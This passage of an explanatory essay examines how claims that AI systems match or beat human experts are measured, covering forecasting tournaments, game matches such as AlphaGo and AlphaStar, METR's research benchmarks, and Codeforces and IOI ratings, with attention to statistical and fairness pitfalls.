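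A non-significant gap doesn't prove equality, because a test with very few questions would almost never find a significant gap, however large the true one was. The interval is more informative. A gap of 0.26 with a p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the interval in the last row of the table. Either the professionals or the bots could really be 6 points better. But the summer results rule out a gap as large as the one in the second quarter of 2025, so the bots have caught up a great deal.

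To support a claim of equality, researchers should decide in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then check whether the whole interval lies within that margin. The summer bots and professionals count as equal with a margin of 10 points either way, but not with a margin of 5. Hardly anyone would care whether the professionals' lead of 0.26 is real, and finding out would take about 600 times as many questions.

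The result can also depend on the measure. In the spring season, which Wilson (2026) analysed in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions they shared with the bots. The exact interval for that share, about 53% to 73%, excludes an even split. Yet the average scores were nearly equal, because the bots tended to win by larger margins. For the same forecasts, it was therefore true both that professionals beat bots on most questions and that there was no significant difference in average score.

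The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* relies more heavily on non-significant differences. (Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records.) The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for the top system, made by the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for three others. The institute counts all four as indistinguishable from the superforecasters. It acknowledges that the intervals overlap substantially and that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation, because it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. "Likely" seems fair for Cassi AI's system, which scored above the superforecasters on questions drawn from prediction markets. But a p-value of 0.14 is weak evidence for parity, since a system somewhat worse than the superforecasters would often get the same result.

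### Which ten bots?

There were 274 bots in the summer season. A team of the best ten scored −0.26 against the professionals, but when Metaculus combined the forecasts of all 274, the score fell to −12.08. So the claim that bots are about as good as professional forecasters holds for a team of the best ten but not for a team of all the bots.

Comparing the best bots with professionals is reasonable, since the professionals are also a small, selected group. But the comparison can mislead if the bots were selected by their results on the same questions. If 274 equally good bots answered the same questions and their luck was independent, the top one would score nearly three standard errors above the average. It would appear much better than the others but would do no better than them on new questions.

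Metaculus avoided this problem in its spring season by ranking the bots on questions that the professionals had not answered and comparing the top ten with the professionals on the rest. A bot that was lucky in the first set got no advantage in the second. Public leaderboards usually lack this safeguard. When someone compares the highest of several hundred entries with a human score, that entry's score reflects luck as well as skill, and the share due to luck grows with the number of entries.

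Combining forecasts also helps, because individual errors partly cancel out. Wilson reports that when Metaculus ranked people and bots individually in summer 2026, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. The list had 274 bots and only ten professionals, so the bots had many more chances at a lucky high score, which makes the professionals' top four places more impressive. In the spring, though, professionals held nine of the top ten.

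### First place in an open tournament

At almost the same time, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and machines. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reported the September result, the first win by an AI. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) cites the Cup and ForecastBench as evidence that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions.

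The two Metaculus results are compatible because the team comparison measures the average difference between two fixed groups, while a tournament shows who came first, which depends partly on luck. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the Cup has only about fifty questions a season, that luck plays a large part, and that humans took the top two places in the spring. The standings can also change late. The 20 August leaderboard in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) has a bot first with 661 points, followed by two humans with 621 and 588. A few weeks later, bots held the top two places.

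The first two places are therefore weak evidence that AI systems are better than the best people. The top ten as a whole is more informative, because AI systems would need much more luck to take half of it. They held five of those places in August, according to De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company. Together with the team comparison, this is good evidence that the best AI forecasters are close to the best humans. It is fair to call them equal, but the evidence that AI systems beat the best humans still comes mostly from one short tournament.

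### Stopping early and choosing the best run

An interval can also be wrong because of results that readers never see. Suppose a program is exactly as good as its opponent. If the developer plays 1,000 games and checks the result once, there is a 5% chance that the 95% interval will wrongly exclude equality. If the developer checks after every hundred games and stops as soon as the interval excludes equality, which statisticians call optional stopping, the chance rises to about 19%. Stopping at a favorable moment is even easier in a shorter series. When two equal players play ten games, there is a 55% chance that a particular player will be ahead by two at some point.

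The simplest remedy is to fix the number of games in advance. Another is to use a sequential test, which allows repeated checks but requires stronger evidence at each one. Stopping for a reason unrelated to the score doesn't cause this problem. For example, DeepMind cut short one round of AlphaStar's anonymous games because players had spotted the accounts, not because AlphaStar was ahead.

Unreported attempts have a similar effect. If twenty teams each enter a program in a five-game match against an equally strong opponent, there is a 47% chance that at least one program will win 5–0. That match may be widely publicized while the other nineteen go unreported. This can happen without any dishonesty, because teams rarely publicize a narrow loss to a professional.

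A developer can also run the same model several times and report the best score, because language models are partly random and their scores vary between runs. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 exam questions correctly, its score will average 80 with a standard deviation of 4, and the best of ten independent runs will average about 86. If people take the exam once each and their scores also average 80, with a standard deviation of 10, choosing the best run moves the model from the 50th percentile to the 73rd.

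Running a model many times is good practice because the average of ten runs is a much better estimate than a single run. Repeated runs, such as those on the 2026 IOI problems, are misleading only if the developer doesn't report how many there were or reports the best score without the average.

### When a short match is enough

A short match can be convincing evidence for some claims but not for others. A 2–0 win over a champion is compatible with a chance of winning each game as low as 16%, which would put the program about 290 Elo points below the champion. In chess, if the champion is rated 2800, the program would be rated about 2510, which is still grandmaster strength. Two games therefore can't show that a program is better than the champion, but they can easily show that it is better than almost everyone else, provided that the champion was trying and had no unusual handicap.

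How convincing a match result should be also depends on earlier evidence. A player with an 80% chance of winning each game has a 41% chance of winning a five-game match 4–1, while a player equal to their opponent has a 16% chance. A 4–1 win therefore multiplies the odds that the program is stronger rather than equal by about 2.6. Someone who began with even odds should end at 2.6 to 1, which is not decisive. But if earlier tests had already made the odds 9 to 1, the match would raise them to about 24 to 1. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 the previous October, so the match against Lee was not the only evidence of its strength.

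Winning margins can add information that a count of wins leaves out. The AtCoder exhibition in 2026 was a single contest, but OpenAI's system scored nearly twice as many points as the human runner-up. A program that was only slightly better than the finalists would be unlikely to win like that. (Margins are less useful in Go, where a program that maximises its chance of winning may be content to win by half a point.)

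Long matches against experts also take a lot of time and money. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) reports that four professionals played from morning to evening for 20 days to test Libratus, a program for two-player poker, with $200,000 in prize money. In a game with less luck, a one-sided match can be much shorter. The Stratego program Ataraxos played only 20 games against the champion Pim Niemeijer and won 15 of the 16 that were not draws. The exact confidence interval for its share of decisive games runs from 70% to 99.8%, so 20 games were enough to show that it was the stronger player in that match.

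## Did both sides have the same time, speed and tools?

Over New Year 2017, an account called Master played many of the world's best Go professionals online and won 60 straight games in a week. DeepMind then confirmed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo. Sixty games are enough for a claim of this kind, since the exact binomial method gives a true win rate of at least 94% against such opponents, which corresponds to a lead of about 480 Elo points.

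In all but one of these games, though, each player had only 20 or 30 seconds per move. In the other, the 64-year-old Nie Weiping got a minute. Professionals have hours in a major tournament. A time control is the rule that sets how much time each side has for a move, a game or a task, and a win rate at one time control may not hold at another.

### Why short time limits usually favour machines

A chess or Go program starts calculating as soon as its opponent moves, and it can examine thousands of positions in the first second. A person needs a few seconds to take in what has changed and much longer to check a plan for mistakes. With 30 seconds per move, the person often has to play the first reasonable idea without fully checking it.

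Extra time usually helps the program less than it helps a human. The number of possible positions multiplies with each move it looks ahead, so doubling its time lets it search only slightly further.

Suppose that each doubling of thinking time makes a person 100 rating points stronger and a program 60 points stronger, so the program's lead shrinks by 40 points. If the program leads by 200 points in five-minute games, its expected score is 76%. In 20-minute games, after two doublings, its lead is 120 points and its expected score is 67%. In 160-minute games, the two are equal.

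Real results have followed this pattern. In 1998 the chess program Rebel played eight games against Viswanathan Anand, then the second-ranked player in the world, at three time controls:

| Time for each player | Games | Rebel's score | Anand's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes, plus 5 seconds per move | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 2 | 1½ | ½ |
| 2 hours for the first 40 moves | 2 | ½ | 1½ |

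Rebel won 5–3 overall, but that score depends on how many games of each kind the organisers scheduled. At the same scoring rates, Rebel would have won eight five-minute games 6–2 and lost eight slow ones 2–6. Two slow games are very weak evidence by themselves, but computers also reached other milestones in fast games first. A program first beat a grandmaster in a blitz game in 1977 and in a slow tournament game in 1988. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a five-minute game to the program Fritz in 1994, but didn't lose a slow game to a computer until IBM's Deep Blue beat him in one in 1996. Deep Blue won a match against him the following year. The best chess programs would now beat any person in a match at any practical time control.

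The pattern has exceptions. In AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui, each player had an hour plus some extra time. The two also played five informal games with 30 seconds per move, and Fan won two. Perhaps the early AlphaGo benefited more from the extra thinking time than Fan did. The difference could also be luck. If the time control had no effect, both of Fan's wins would fall among the five fast games 22% of the time.

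DeepMind tested Master in slow games in May 2017. Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, had three hours per game and lost all three. Five professionals who discussed their moves together also lost. A 3–0 score is compatible with a true win rate as low as 29%, so the slow match alone is weak evidence. But for slow games to be even, the extra time would have had to help Ke about 480 Elo points more than it helped Master, which is hard to believe after three straight losses. The online results were therefore a good guide to the slow games, though nobody could have been sure of this in January.

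### AlphaStar against TLO and MaNa

StarCraft II has no turns, so a player who gives orders faster gets more done. AlphaStar played its anonymous games in 2019 under limits that DeepMind had set in consultation with professionals. Its first matches against professionals had looser limits. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examines how much those limits mattered.

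| Date | Opponent | What AlphaStar could see | AlphaStar's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 December 2018 | TLO | The whole map | Won 5–0 |
| 19 December 2018 | MaNa | The whole map | Won 5–0 |
| 24 January 2019 | MaNa | About one screen at a time | Lost 0–1 |

TLO normally plays Zerg, but this version of AlphaStar could only play Protoss against Protoss, so he had to use a race that was not his speciality. The first 5–0 is therefore weaker evidence about professional players than it seems. MaNa, who was ranked higher and specialised in Protoss, was a much better test. DeepMind trained its agents for another week before his match. It also used a different agent in each of the eleven games, which made it harder for either player to learn from a defeat.

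The game sent AlphaStar a list of units and buildings with their positions, health and other properties, instead of a screen image, and AlphaStar returned exact coordinates. "The whole map" in the table means that AlphaStar saw everything in view of its own units at once. Other enemy units were hidden from it, as they are from a person. A person sees only one part of the map at a time and has to move the game's camera to look elsewhere, which takes time and attention. AlphaStar used its wider view to control groups of units in several places at the same time.

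For the live game in January, DeepMind trained a new agent that had to move a camera. MaNa found that the agent responded badly to small raids on its base. It chased his flying transport with aircraft that couldn't shoot at flying targets. He kept raiding and won.

Besides using a camera, the new agent had trained for half as long as the agents that beat MaNa, so its loss doesn't show that AlphaStar had won only because it could see everything. Korzekwa points out that agents with that shorter training had lost 94% of their practice games against the ones that beat MaNa. The earlier agents might also have had the new agent's weakness, which MaNa hadn't yet found when he played them. DeepMind's announcement reports that in internal tests an agent with a camera was almost as strong as one without, which would make the short training a more likely cause of the loss than the camera.

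One game is too little evidence to show why the program lost, because even a program with a true win rate of 69%, the lowest compatible with the ten earlier wins, would lose 31% of its games. Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the short training both contributed to the loss.

### How a low average hid a high speed

StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute (APM). DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's reaction time and the number of actions it could take, and claimed that it played at about human speed. The basic numbers seem to support this. In Korzekwa's analysis of the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar was slower both on average and at its peak:

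| | MaNa | AlphaStar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average APM over the game | 270 | 180 |
| Highest APM over five seconds | 615 | 495 |
| Activity at the peak | Switching back and forth between groups of units | Fighting a battle |

MaNa's actions per minute (APM) peaked early in the game, when he kept switching between selecting his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. Players may do this to warm up their fingers or to watch two things at once. It has little effect on the game, but every switch counts as an action. When Korzekwa added pointless clicks in a game against the computer, his APM rose from 50 to 130, and he did about as well as before.

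AlphaStar made no such pointless clicks. It concentrated its actions in the battles that decided the game, where it moved individual units out of danger, focused its fire on the weakest enemies and timed special abilities precisely.

Comparing average speeds can mislead. In a ten-minute game with one minute of fighting, a person might take 270 actions every minute, while a program takes 145 in each of the nine quiet minutes and 495 in the minute of fighting. The program averages 180 actions per minute, a third fewer than the person, but acts almost twice as fast during the fighting, when speed matters most.

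For a fairer comparison, Korzekwa measured how fast professionals act while fighting in 15 recorded tournament games. Outside combat, they often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute (APM) over five seconds. During combat, they mostly peaked at 200 to 350 APM, and it was not clear that anyone exceeded 450 once pointless clicks and orders unrelated to the battle were left out. The lowest combat peak for a winning player was 215 APM, while AlphaStar's lowest peak in a game it won against MaNa was just under 500. That is about 41 actions in five seconds, compared with 17 to 29 for most of the professionals.

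A burst of very fast play by a human can be easier than it looks. Serral, then one of the best StarCraft II players in the world, once took 100 actions in ten seconds, a rate of 600 per minute. But about a third of them came from holding down a key to give many units the same order.

These measurements are rough. Korzekwa had to judge by eye whether players were mainly fighting, and the software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds, which matters when the interval is only five seconds. He had asked StarCraft fans to name exceptionally fast players, so the sample probably overstates the speed of an ordinary professional, but AlphaStar was still faster than all of them in combat. Korzekwa seems right to conclude that AlphaStar's speed substantially influenced the result. It is harder to say whether AlphaStar would have lost at human speed, because nobody replayed the match with stricter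 limits.

For the anonymous games later in 2019, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds. That is 264 actions per minute (APM), but the game may count one of these actions as three if it includes selecting a unit, giving an order and choosing a target. A speed limit is therefore hard to interpret without a definition of an action. In the recordings Korzekwa looked at, AlphaStar's peaks had fallen to at most 380 APM and did not occur in combat.

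AlphaStar earned its 99.8% ranking under these tighter limits, so the claim that it beat most players didn't depend on its earlier speed or on seeing the whole map. Its 5–0 wins over professionals might have depended on those advantages.

### Seven kinds of unequal conditions

Speed and vision are only two of the ways in which a contest can be unequal. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, propose seven dimensions of fairness:

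| Dimension | What may differ | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | The information each side receives, and its form | OpenAI Five received the health of every unit in sight; a person has to click on units one by one |
| Output | The available actions, and their speed and precision | AlphaStar gave orders by coordinates and could not misclick |
| Experience | The amount and kind of practice | Some AlphaStar agents trained for the equivalent of 200 years |
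| Knowledge | Access to information that others compiled | Deep Blue could look up stored openings and endgames |
| Compute | Computing power | Deep Blue could try out moves in its memory; a person may not use a second board |
| Psychological | The effects of fear, stress and tiredness | Kasparov needed rest and Deep Blue did not |
| Common sense | General knowledge of the world | A person knows without practice that dragons are usually dangerous |

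Most of these differences favour machines, but people have a strong advantage in common sense. A person who starts a new video game can guess that coins are worth collecting and that fire should be avoided. A program without that knowledge has to learn this by trial and error.

Canaan and colleagues observe that organisers of contests between people mostly regulate input and output, for example through weight classes or bans on certain drugs, and treat other differences as part of a competitor's skill. A chess player who has memorised more openings or stays calm under pressure deserves to win, but a machine with the same advantages may seem unfair. This is a double standard, though it may be partly justified because a human champion had to learn those openings, and spectators admire that as part of the achievement.

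Which dimensions matter also depends on the game. A human assistant placed AlphaGo's stones, and using a robot arm instead would not have made it a better Go player or the match fairer. Physical ability does matter for a robot football team, because movement is part of football. Canaan and colleagues cite a proposal that such robots should not run much faster than people, so that a win would clearly be at football rather than at a similar game.

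Adjusting the conditions can also go too far in either direction. If Deep Blue may consult stored openings and try out moves, perhaps Kasparov should be allowed a book and an extra board. Further allowances of this kind would eventually give Kasparov his own chess program, and the match would then be between two programs. Removing the machine's advantages one by one leads to a similar problem, since everything it does is calculation. Canaan and colleagues conclude that only a system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human could compete on completely fair terms. They don't dismiss results from unequal contests, but in effect advise asking which differences are relevant to the particular claim.

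### When the winner depends on the number of hours

The same problem arises with tasks that allow both sides hours or days. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, released a benchmark called RE-Bench. It contains seven AI research tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster. 61 human experts made a total of 71 eight-hour attempts at these tasks. METR also gave the tasks to agents based on language models of the time, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview.

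| Total time per task | Which side scored higher |
| --- | --- |
| 2 hours | The best agents, with four times the experts' score |
| 8 hours | The experts, narrowly |
| 32 hours | The experts, with twice the best agent's score |

Someone could accurately report from this experiment either that AI agents do four times as well as experts or that experts do twice as well as AI agents, depending on the number of hours allowed.

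The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, so they had usable results while the experts were still reading the code. The experts then made better use of the remaining time. The fourfold gap at two hours also sounds larger than it was. METR gave the unimproved starting code a score of zero, and many experts had barely begun to improve it at two hours, so four times their score may still be a modest improvement.

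For the 32-hour expert result, METR took the best of several eight-hour attempts, so the last row in effect compares a small group of people with a larger group of agent runs. Agents often did better with many short attempts than with one long one, and they could make those attempts at the same time. If sixteen copies of an agent each work for the same half hour, they use eight hours in total but finish in thirty minutes. This counts as eight hours if the comparison is about total effort, and as half an hour if it is about how soon the work is done.

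The 2024 agents are a poor guide to current ones. In March 2026, METR (2026) wrote that the high RE-Bench scores of a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, "seem legitimate". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The lead that experts had at longer time budgets in 2024 has therefore mostly disappeared on tasks of this kind.

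People still did better on some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. A program's running time is easy to check, so a model can try many versions and keep the fastest. It is much harder to check whether a research idea is worth pursuing, so producing a hundred ideas an hour helps less when someone still has to pick the good one. Kinniment and colleagues do find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

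### What a 27-hour time horizon means

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks on which the model should succeed half the time. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

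A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take people 27 hours. The 27 hours measure the difficulty of the tasks in human time, not how long the model works, and it may finish much sooner. The horizon does not show that the model beats half of experts, because a particular expert might succeed at more or fewer of those tasks. It also does not show how a person and a model would compare with equal time.

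Human times are also uncertain. METR averages the times of only the people who succeeded. Suppose three of five people finish a task in two hours and the other two give up after eight. METR's average would be two hours, but the task is clearly harder than that for a typical member of the group. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

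Noise in the human times might instead make AI horizons look too long. METR estimated in March that correcting for it might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler calculated that if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 10 hours could then really be about 4 hours or 23.

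The growth rate of the horizon is much more reliable than its length in hours. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. The growth rate could still be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

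### Which tools did the people have?

A human baseline also depends on the tools people are allowed to use. Many programmers now work with AI, so comparing an AI agent with a programmer who has no AI may not reflect the options a company is choosing between.

The choice of tool can make a large difference. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

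A new agent would have looked better with the second group as its human baseline than with the first. A fair description of the baseline would be "people with Opus 4.6", because the result measures both the people and the model. The study didn't compare either group with AI agents working alone, so it doesn't show how much the people in either group added.

### Equal conditions or practical advantage?

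Criticism of AlphaStar's speed was reasonable. Korzekwa argues that we already know computers can act faster than people and track more things at once, so it is more interesting to find out whether they make better decisions. Speed can hide bad decisions, because a player with perfect control of its army can survive mistakes that would cost a slower player the game. In recordings from the anonymous games, players who believed they had met AlphaStar saw it make mistakes of this kind, trapping itself in its own base with badly placed buildings and sticking to a plan that wasn't working.

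To claim that a system is a better strategist than people, someone needs to rule out that it won by being faster. The simplest way is to limit its speed and see whether it still wins. Similarly, if a system and experts each have two hours, and the system does better only because it can test a hundred versions in that time, the result isn't evidence that it understands the problem better.

Others think speed should count. Canaan and colleagues cite the argument that AlphaStar was meant to develop methods for complicated real-world problems, so it was good that it learned to exploit its advantages. A system that has to respond to thousands of events a second should be as fast as possible, and nobody would slow it down to be fair to the people who used to do the work. Some human contests also reward speed, such as programming contests in which earlier submissions score more.

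In StarCraft, speed is also hard to separate from thinking. Professionals can press keys 600 times a minute, so when they slow down in combat, it is partly because they have to decide what each unit should do. They decide much faster than amateurs, and players regard this as skill. If AlphaStar also decides faster, a limit on its actions removes part of what it is good at. But this doesn't justify all of its speed, because people also have to aim a mouse accurately and AlphaStar did not. APM counts don't separate the time a person spends deciding from the time spent aiming.

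People who favour equal conditions and people who favour actual working conditions are mostly answering different questions. Equal conditions help show why a system wins, for example whether it plans better or has better judgement, while actual working conditions help show whether it would do a job better than the people who do it now. The two-hour result on RE-Bench is relevant to a company that needs faster code by this evening, but it would have badly misled a company planning a month of research in 2024.

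If an AI system's speed counts because it is useful, its cost should count too. Canaan and colleagues note that it would be impractical to replace people with a system that costs several times as much as they do. A claim of practical usefulness also requires test conditions, including time limits, that match the real job. For instance, pathologists who have to read slides unusually quickly for an experiment are a poor baseline for a hospital that lets them take longer.

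Readers don't have to choose between the two views when a system wins under both sets of conditions. Master beat professionals who had 30 seconds per move, and later beat the best of them when he had three hours. AlphaStar's record is more mixed. It beat most ranked players under limits that professionals had helped to set, but its only wins in announced matches against professionals came before DeepMind introduced those limits.

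## How are AI systems ranked among human programmers?

OpenAI ranked o3 at the 99.8th percentile based on twelve simulated contests. In a simulated contest, a model attempts a past contest, and the developer inserts its score into the human standings. The developer also decides how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use and how to count its time, and these decisions can change its rating by hundreds of points.

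### A simulated contest, step by step

A Codeforces round usually lasts two to two and a half hours and has six to ten problems. A program earns points only if it passes every hidden test within limits on running time and memory. Harder problems are worth more, and contestants lose points for solving a problem late or after failed attempts.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* explains how OpenAI turned o3's programs into a rating:

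1. OpenAI chose 12 contests from December 2023 to August 2024 that were open to the site's strongest contestants ("Division 1"). All of them took place after o3's training data ended.
2. o3 wrote 1,162 programs for each problem, and a scoring function that OpenAI had trained ranked them.
3. OpenAI submitted the ten best-ranked programs and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed.
4. For each solved problem, o3 received the median score of the people who had solved it with the same number of failed attempts.
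5. o3's total score gave it a place in each contest's standings. OpenAI then looked for the rating that made those places most likely, given the ratings of the human contestants.

The second and third steps matter a great deal. Scoring that counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds is called pass@k, so OpenAI used a form of pass@10. But the ten attempts were the best of 1,162, which is much better than ten ordinary attempts. The paper lists how many of the 1,162 programs were correct for each problem, and adding up these success rates shows how o3 would have done under other rules:

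| Programs submitted for each problem | Problems solved, out of 102 |
| --- | --- |
| One, picked at random | about 46 |
| Ten, picked at random | about 62 |
| The ten best-ranked of 1,162 | 73 |

On one problem, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten random picks would have included a correct one 5% of the time, but the first program OpenAI submitted was one of the six. Neither the ten submissions nor the ranking is unfair in itself, because human contestants may also submit more than once and choose which of their ideas to submit, but they can't write 1,162 programs for a problem in two hours.

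The fourth step works against o3. A model can attempt every problem at once, and OpenAI writes that o3 would have received a higher rating if its real thinking time on a large enough cluster of computers had been counted. The median is a reasonable compromise for measuring how well o3 solves problems, and it removes an advantage that o3 would have had in a real contest.

Two smaller choices probably helped o3. During a contest, people see only the results of preliminary tests, while o3's submissions ran against the full set. OpenAI argues that this made little difference because the preliminary tests in Division 1 are strict. OpenAI also left out one contest because it had an interactive problem, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge, and that problem was inconvenient to grade. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that a similar model, o4-mini, did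 much worse on interactive problems than on most others.

(The formula that OpenAI prints for the fifth step lacks the "1 +" in the denominator of the Elo formula. Taken literally, it would give a contestant a 100% chance of finishing above someone with the same rating. This looks like a misprint, since OpenAI checked that its method recovers the known ratings of human contestants.)

### Turning a place into a rating

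Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CODEELO*, published a similar method that other researchers can use. Suppose that n people with ratings r_1 to r_n enter a contest and the model finishes in place m. CodeElo finds the rating r that satisfies

m = the sum, over all n people, of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400))

Each term is the chance that one of the people finishes above a model rated r, so the sum is the expected number of people who finish above it. A higher r makes every term smaller, so a computer can find the right r by trying values.

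Say a model finishes first in a contest against three people rated 1200, 1600 and 2000. Then m is 1, and the terms have to add up to 1:

| Trial rating | Term for 1200 | Term for 1600 | Term for 2000 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1600 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.50 |
| 1813 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2000 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The model's rating is about 1813, which is lower than the rating of one of the people it beat. Even though it won, the formula as printed treats it as if one person had finished above it. If the formula used the true number, zero, the model would have no finite rating, like a program that wins all of its games.

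This shift of one place hardly matters for a model that comes 3,000th, but it determines the rating of a model that comes first. If everyone in the contest is rated 1500, a model gets a rating of 2700 for coming first against 1,000 people and 3100 for coming first against 10,000, even if it writes exactly the same programs in both contests. A rating based on first places against weaker contestants is therefore weak evidence of how the model would do against people rated 3000.

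This problem arises in practice because developers use this method for very strong systems. *Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system reached ratings above 3000 in 12 simulated Codeforces rounds. Some of these were Division 2 rounds, which are for people with ratings up to 2100. The paper also calls the rounds "post-cutoff", meaning they took place after the models' training data ended, but their numbers (952 to 963) put them between two rounds that OpenAI dates to April and August 2024. The system ran on much newer models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose training data could easily include the solutions.

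Some of CodeElo's other rules are stricter than OpenAI's, and others are more lenient. Quan and colleagues allow eight attempts, with no selection from a larger set. They also assume that the model submits within the first minute, so it loses no points for time. They submit the model's programs to the real Codeforces judge, which avoids mistakes in copying its tests.

Quan and colleagues found that most models' ratings varied from one contest to the next with a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points. Averaging over their 54 contests reduced the standard error to around 50 points. OpenAI used only 12 contests. If o3's ratings had a standard deviation of 400 points, the standard error of its overall rating would be about 115 points and its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 2500 to 2950. o3 may have been steadier than this, because the models in CodeElo solved so few problems that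 solving one more changed their ratings a lot. Even 2500 is above 99% of active Codeforces users, so the claim that o3 beat most of them is safe, but its place among the top 200 is much less certain.

### The same model under different rules

OpenAI reported a Codeforces rating of 2719 for o4-mini, but Zheng and colleagues gave the same model, at its high-effort setting, a rating of 2116. A contestant rated 2719 should finish above one rated 2116 about 97% of the time.

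The two figures could both be right, because OpenAI allowed several attempts and let the model run its programs in a terminal, while Zheng and colleagues allowed one attempt and no tools. Without a terminal, a model can't test its program on the examples in the problem statement. Zheng and colleagues compared 125 failed submissions by another model, o3-mini, with 125 by people of similar rating, and found that 45 more of the model's submissions had failed on those examples.

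When Zheng and colleagues gave o4-mini up to ten attempts instead of one at its medium setting, its rating rose from 1793 to 2334. They suspect that tools explain most of the remaining gap of almost 400 points to OpenAI's reported rating. But with one attempt, the medium setting also rated 323 points below the high setting. If the high setting had kept this lead over ten attempts, it would have reached about 2660. Tools would then explain only about 60 points, assuming that OpenAI also used the high setting. Zheng and colleagues could not check whether the lead would hold because each extra attempt at the high setting cost about $200 across the benchmark, and they stopped at three.

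Allowing a model one attempt without tools is too strict for a comparison with human contestants, who can run their own code and try again after a failure during a Codeforces round. The 2116 rating is more useful as a measure of what the model can work out without feedback. Even that rating put o4-mini in the top 1.5% of contestants, so it beat most of them, and the dispute over 600 rating points is about whether it belonged among the elite.

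Zheng and colleagues concluded that models were still far behind human grandmasters, partly because none of the models they tested solved any problem rated above 3000. In OpenAI's simulations, o3 solved three of the 22 problems above that level with ten selected attempts. Both results date from the first half of 2025, and newer systems do far better.

The method for selecting which programs to submit can make a large difference to a rating, even when the model stays the same. OpenAI's o1-ioi, a model trained for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), had a Codeforces rating of 1807 (93rd percentile). The rating rose to 2092 (96th percentile) when OpenAI discarded programs that failed the public tests, and to 2214 (98th percentile) with a more elaborate selection method.

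o1-ioi then took part in the 2024 olympiad itself, with the same ten hours and 50 submissions per problem as the students. The olympiad divides each problem into subtasks and counts a contestant's best result on each one, so a failed submission costs nothing except one of the 50 chances. o1-ioi wrote thousands of programs per problem, and its score depended on which ones OpenAI's selection method submitted:

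| Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
| --- | --- |
| 50, picked at random | 156 |
| 50, picked by OpenAI's selection method | 213 |
| 10,000 | 362.14 |

The official score of 213 put o1-ioi at the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions, it would have passed the gold medal threshold of about 360, but that score isn't comparable with a student's because the judge would have found the good programs for it. The difference between the two scores shows that o1-ioi could often write a correct program but couldn't identify which one was correct. OpenAI later tested o3 on the same problems, and it scored 395.64 with 50 submissions, reaching gold without the extra ones.

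The programming language also affects a model's rating. Quan and colleagues found that models chose Python more than 95% of the time when the prompt didn't specify a language. But every model they tested in both languages earned a higher rating in C++, which runs faster and accounted for about 80% of human submissions. A developer who doesn't specify a language may therefore underestimate the model.

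### The same rating at different percentiles

After the developer has a rating, the percentile still depends on which people it covers. OpenAI's paper and CodeElo's table of human ratings disagree most about weak models:

| Model | Rating | Percentile in OpenAI's paper | Percentile in CodeElo's table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4o | 808 | 11th | 31st |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | 63rd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | 92nd |
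| o1-ioi, without selection | 1807 | 93rd | 95th |
| o1-ioi, with full selection | 2214 | 98th | 99th |

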